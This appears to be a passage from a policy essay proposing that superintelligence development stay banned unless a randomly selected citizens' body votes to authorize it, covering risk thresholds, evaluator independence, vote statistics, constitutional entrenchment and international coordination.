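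A company should not decide for itself when such a limit applies. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI assistance doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two documents about it from consecutive days in November 2026. One stated that the company's newest model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The other told investors that Anthropic had met it, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole. A law would have applied that week if it tested research programmes, but not if it tested single models.

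The permission requirement should cover training runs and automated research programmes, whether the developer plans to release the resulting system or only use it internally. If independent evaluators can't tell whether a project would reach the prohibited level, the developer should have to seek permission.

### The wording, and who judges what

Citizens should vote on the text of the permission itself, so that officials cannot fill in the details afterwards. The text should name the developer, describe the system and its limits, and specify who can stop the project.

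Mongolia's constitutional referendums already work roughly this way. Under the procedure law published by the country's parliament, members vote on the draft clause by clause and settle the text before the public votes.

The law could have one group write the conditions and another vote on them, since writing them takes months and answering yes or no takes only a weekend. A citizens' assembly of 50 to 100 members could draft the conditions with legal help and publish every change that officials asked for. A fresh sample of several hundred could then vote on the result. They would find it easier to say no than people who had spent months on the text, as the Paris assembly's members had on their homelessness bill. An independent council should write the ballot question, and a court should be able to hear complaints about the wording.

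Under Xiyue's division of labour, evaluators would estimate the risk and citizens would decide whether to accept it. These tasks are hard to separate in practice, because technical-looking numbers often contain value judgements. For example, a confidential Anthropic draft obtained by Politico proposed that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Engineers can't work out the right thresholds from the evidence, because choosing them means deciding how much harm to accept.

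The citizens should set the acceptable level of risk before the evaluators report, or officials could pick a limit that the applicant's system happens to meet. The law would also have to specify which estimate counts when the evaluators disagree. Suppose the citizens accept a risk of 1 per cent, and the evaluators' median estimate is 0.5 per cent but their highest is 10 per cent. The project would qualify under the median but not under the highest estimate. Using the highest is more cautious, which matters for an irreversible step, but it lets one very pessimistic evaluator block everything. A compromise would be to use the second- or third-highest estimate from a panel whose members the regulator had fixed in advance.

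### Secret evidence and interested experts

An applicant will know far more about its system than anyone who has to judge it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that people outside these labs can't see what happens inside them. The company proposes to report how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its own risk assessors have. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a similar arrangement in California's law, under which companies design the safeguards and disclose evidence while government bodies check their claims.

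Under an authorization law, the public would have more leverage, because a company that withheld evidence would not get permission. Commercial secrecy would be a weak excuse for withholding it. Laboratories usually keep their training compute confidential, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures put the company at a competitive disadvantage, but he thought the issue was important enough to publish them anyway.

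Dangerous details are harder to handle, because organisers can't hand 500 people instructions for a weapon or a description of how a model evades its monitors. They could draw a dozen participants by lot, clear them to inspect the full file with technical help, and have them report whether the summary for everyone else is fair. Lobbyists and foreign intelligence services would have reason to seek out those twelve, so the organisers would have to keep their names secret until after the vote. A useful backup would be a simple rule that evidence the participants can't examine even in summary does not count in favour of permission.

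The process should be publicly funded, perhaps through a levy on all large developers, so that no applicant pays for its own hearing. The evaluators also need to be independent of the applicant, since Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators chosen by a company could reassure its rivals. Even careful selection can't guarantee independence in such a small field. In its contributor list, *Trust but Verify* notes that one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected the report. But an expert witness may well hope to work for the applicant one day, so the law could bar witnesses from accepting money from the applicant for several years, although some good witnesses would then decline to appear.

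Experts also disagree deeply about the risk. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. An average would hide that disagreement, so participants need to hear both high and low estimates, the reasons for them, and the evidence that would change each expert's mind.

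South Korea's method of letting two camps write the briefing suits this kind of dispute. The organisers would need a fixed deadline and the power to appoint substitute authors, so that opponents of authorization couldn't prolong the ban by walking out.

### What happens after a yes, a no or no vote

A yes vote should permit only what the text describes. If the system had abilities that the developer had not predicted, the permission would lapse and the developer would need another vote. An expiry date would stop a developer from using consent years later, after opinion or the evidence had changed.

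Since nobody can be sure of recalling a superintelligent system, consent should also come in stages. Citizens could first permit a smaller experimental system, under stated limits, and decide about the full one after seeing the results. This would partly answer Ball's objection about safety testing. But every stage creates investors and employees with a stake in the next.

Regulators should not need the citizens' consent to make the rules stricter, because they must be able to suspend a project within hours and lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve. But relaxing a limit or granting an exemption should require consent, since an agency could otherwise end the ban gradually.

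If citizens refuse authorization, the ban stays in place, but the law has to specify how soon a government may ask again. Mongolia's parliament has to wait eight years after a failed referendum. That seems very long when the evidence about a technology changes so fast, but a wait of a few months would let a government keep asking until it got a yes. Two or three years might be a reasonable compromise, with an earlier vote only if independent evaluators certified that there was important new evidence. The waiting period has to cover the type of system as well as the applicant, or a second company could submit almost the same project a week later.

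The ban should also stay in force if no vote takes place, so that a legislature can't end it by refusing to fund the citizens' body. But opponents of AI could then block every application by never organising a vote. To limit this, the law could guarantee funding and set a deadline for the vote, such as six months from a complete application. If the deadline passed without a vote, the applicant could ask a court to order one, but not to grant the permission.

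### How large a majority

Even a well-run poll can give the wrong answer by chance. Suppose organisers draw 500 people by simple random sampling and all of them take part. Suppose also that true support, the share of the whole public that would vote yes if everyone went through the same deliberation, is 48 per cent. Nobody can observe this figure directly.

If true support is 48 per cent, the share of yes votes in a sample of 500 has a standard error of √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. A majority requires a result only 0.9 standard errors above the true figure, which happens about 18.5 per cent of the time under the normal approximation. If a government could hold five independent polls, the chance of at least one majority would be 1 − 0.815⁵, or about 64 per cent.

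A stricter rule would require the whole 95 per cent confidence interval to lie above 50 per cent. With 500 people, the interval extends about 4.4 points either way, so permission would need about 54.4 per cent, or 272 votes.

| True support | Majority in one poll | Majority in at least one of five | 54.4% in one poll | 54.4% in at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 18.5% | 64% | 0.2% | 1% |
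| 50% | 50% | 97% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 52% | 81.5% | over 99.9% | 14% | 54% |
| 55% | 99% | over 99.9% | 61% | 99% |

Under the stricter rule, if true support were 52 per cent, the majority would fail to get its way in about six polls out of seven. That is defensible only if wrongly authorizing superintelligence is much worse than wrongly refusing to. A result as clear as South Korea's 59.5 per cent would pass under either rule.

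A high threshold also doesn't replace the limit on repeat votes. If the public is evenly divided, there is a 12 per cent chance that at least one of five votes will reach a 54.4 per cent threshold. Sending too many projects to the citizens has a similar effect. If true support were 48 per cent for each of 200 applications, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them reached that threshold.

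These figures assume that everyone invited accepts. In practice most people decline, and the result is biased if supporters and opponents decline at different rates. Suppose 12 per cent of people who would vote yes accept, but only 10 per cent of those who would vote no, perhaps because AI enthusiasts find the subject more appealing. If true support is 48 per cent, yes voters would make up about 52.6 per cent of those who accept (0.0576 out of 0.1096). A single poll would show a majority about 87 per cent of the time, and the chance of reaching 54.4 per cent in at least one of five polls would rise from 1 per cent to about 68 per cent.

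A bigger sample would make this worse, because with 5,000 people the stricter threshold falls to 51.4 per cent, and a single poll with the same bias would pass it about 95 per cent of the time.

The Korean committee reduced the problem by matching its participants to the public's initial views on the reactors. But only about half the people it reached completed the survey that measured those views, and nobody can set a quota for willingness to change one's mind. A law could go further by making service compulsory and paid, like jury duty, and by voiding any vote with too low a response rate. It would still need to allow for a margin of error somewhat wider than 4.4 points, because participants influence one another in their small groups, and 500 of them therefore provide less statistical information than 500 people interviewed separately.

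### Protecting the rule from later governments

An ordinary statute can't bind a later legislature, as the French embryo case showed, so the core rule has to be in the constitution. It would bar any public authority from permitting or carrying out the development of superintelligence without the citizens' consent, and would void any permission given without that consent. The rule has to cover "carrying out" because a government could otherwise build the system itself, in a military or state laboratory, and argue that no permission was needed.

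Someone must also be able to bring a case. The 60 legislators needed for a challenge in France might be hard to find if every large party wanted superintelligence. The constitution could let any resident sue and require the court to freeze the project until it ruled. It would also have to protect the court's jurisdiction from parliament. Mongolia's parliament took away the Constitutional Court's power to review amendments only days after a judgment it disliked. With these protections, judges could check whether the random selection of citizens, their briefing and the vote count followed the rules, without reviewing the decision itself.

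The law would need a separate rule for emergencies. Mongolia's procedure law forbids constitutional amendments during a state of emergency or war, and in the six months before a regular parliamentary election. A similar clause for superintelligence would rule out the common excuse that a rival's progress leaves no time to ask citizens. A government that believed it faced a real military threat might break the clause anyway.

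It is hard to decide how much to put in the constitution. Ziosi and colleagues argue that AI policy in general faces a dilemma, because acting early can entrench rules that don't work, while acting late can leave society exposed to serious risks. A compute threshold written into a constitution might be out of date within a year or two. It would be better to entrench the requirement for consent, the default and the role of the courts, and to leave the measurements to ordinary regulations that officials can tighten, but not loosen, on their own.

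Most constitutions are hard to amend. In the United States, for example, three-quarters of the states have to agree. A statute would be a weaker substitute, useful mainly because it would make going ahead without the citizens' authorization more embarrassing.

### People and developers abroad

Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population. If an American sample approved a system that then escaped human control, the other 96 per cent would suffer the consequences without having had a vote.

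Landemore defends the incomplete representation in her plan for a global consultation by comparing it to early democratic constitutions. Most of them excluded women, and later generations corrected the exclusion and built on the texts rather than discarding them. This is a good defence of a statement of principles, which people can revise, but a much weaker defence of a permission with permanent effects, because the people it left out might never get the chance to correct it.

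A national law could reserve time for witnesses from other countries, but it could hardly give foreigners a vote. A clause added to the international agreement that Scher and colleagues propose could instead require consent from a citizens' body in every member state before the agreement's council relaxed the limits on training, while leaving the council free to tighten them alone. Each additional veto would make approval less likely. If ten national samples each had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, all ten would agree only about 11 per cent of the time. Governments that control the press and the courts could also get whatever answer they wanted from their citizens' bodies. Consent from those bodies would mean little, but a refusal in any other member state would still keep the limits in place.

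A refusal in one country protects people only from developers within that country's reach. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Without enforcement elsewhere, a joint pause by the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before another country caught up.

Developers could also move abroad, since staff can emigrate and a foreign subsidiary can rent computing power. A country could apply its ban to its own citizens and companies wherever they train, and restrict chip exports to places without a ban, but beyond that it would need help from other governments. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites, and no single state could check compliance with that limit worldwide.

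Competition between countries would affect the vote. Landemore and Tang note that the main argument of American companies and officials against binding rules is that China would win. An applicant would surely use the same argument, and people who would refuse if every country refused might approve if they expected a rival to go ahead. The ballot could also ask whether participants would support the project if other leading countries kept a ban. If far fewer people said yes to this question than approved the project, the government would learn that many of its citizens would prefer a treaty.

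### Objections

This process could be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. South Korea's committee took about three months from its creation to its report, and a process with a drafting assembly and a second sample might take closer to a year. The delay is acceptable while the ban holds, since regulators can respond to emergencies without a vote, and a permanent council could prepare briefings before anyone applied. But if the system would cure diseases, people would die waiting for it. And a rival country without a ban could build superintelligence before the citizens reached a decision.

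Another objection is that the subject is too technical. Most members of a random sample will not understand how to test an advanced AI system, but neither will most legislators, who make laws about reactors and medicines with expert advice. The citizens' job is to judge how much risk to accept. A more worrying possibility is that the experts will have no reliable test either, and their estimates will vary too widely to be useful. Even then, an ordinary person can understand that nobody knows whether a system is safe, and while a ban is in place, that is reason enough to refuse authorization.

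Five hundred people may also seem far too few to make an irreversible choice for everyone else. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools can help deliberation include more than tens or hundreds of people, and cites a British consultation before the 2023 AI Safety Summit that handled input from more than 100,000 respondents. But sorting comments from people who chose to write in is quite different from having a random sample hear both sides and vote. The objection is also more about consent than about statistics, and AI tools can't consent on behalf of the people who weren't selected.

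A better rule would let the sample refuse authorization on its own but require further votes for approval. A refusal would stand until the waiting period ended. If the sample approved, the proposal would go to the legislature and then to a national referendum, so that everyone could vote on the irreversible step. The official voter guide would include the sample's reasons, as in Oregon. The main danger during the referendum would be the applicant's advertising, especially in the United States, where the Supreme Court has struck down limits on corporate spending in referendum campaigns.

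Finally, a government could use the citizens to legitimize a decision it had already made. Critics accused Ecolo of something similar over 5G in Brussels. With superintelligence, a government might let companies hire staff and build data centres first, then hold the vote once refusal had become very expensive. A 55 per cent vote in favour would then help it dismiss opponents who had good arguments. The law could make this harder by having evaluators decide when a vote is due, giving opponents half the briefing, and forbidding the applicant to build dedicated facilities before it has permission. That ban would be hard to enforce, because the same data centres can run ordinary AI.

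The main protection is to give a refusal legal force. A government risks little by asking citizens who can only advise, because it can quote an answer it likes and ignore one it doesn't, but it would have to obey a binding refusal. Even then, participants might not feel free to refuse if they believed the whole economy already depended on their approval. One practical check is whether the government published its plan for a refusal before the vote.
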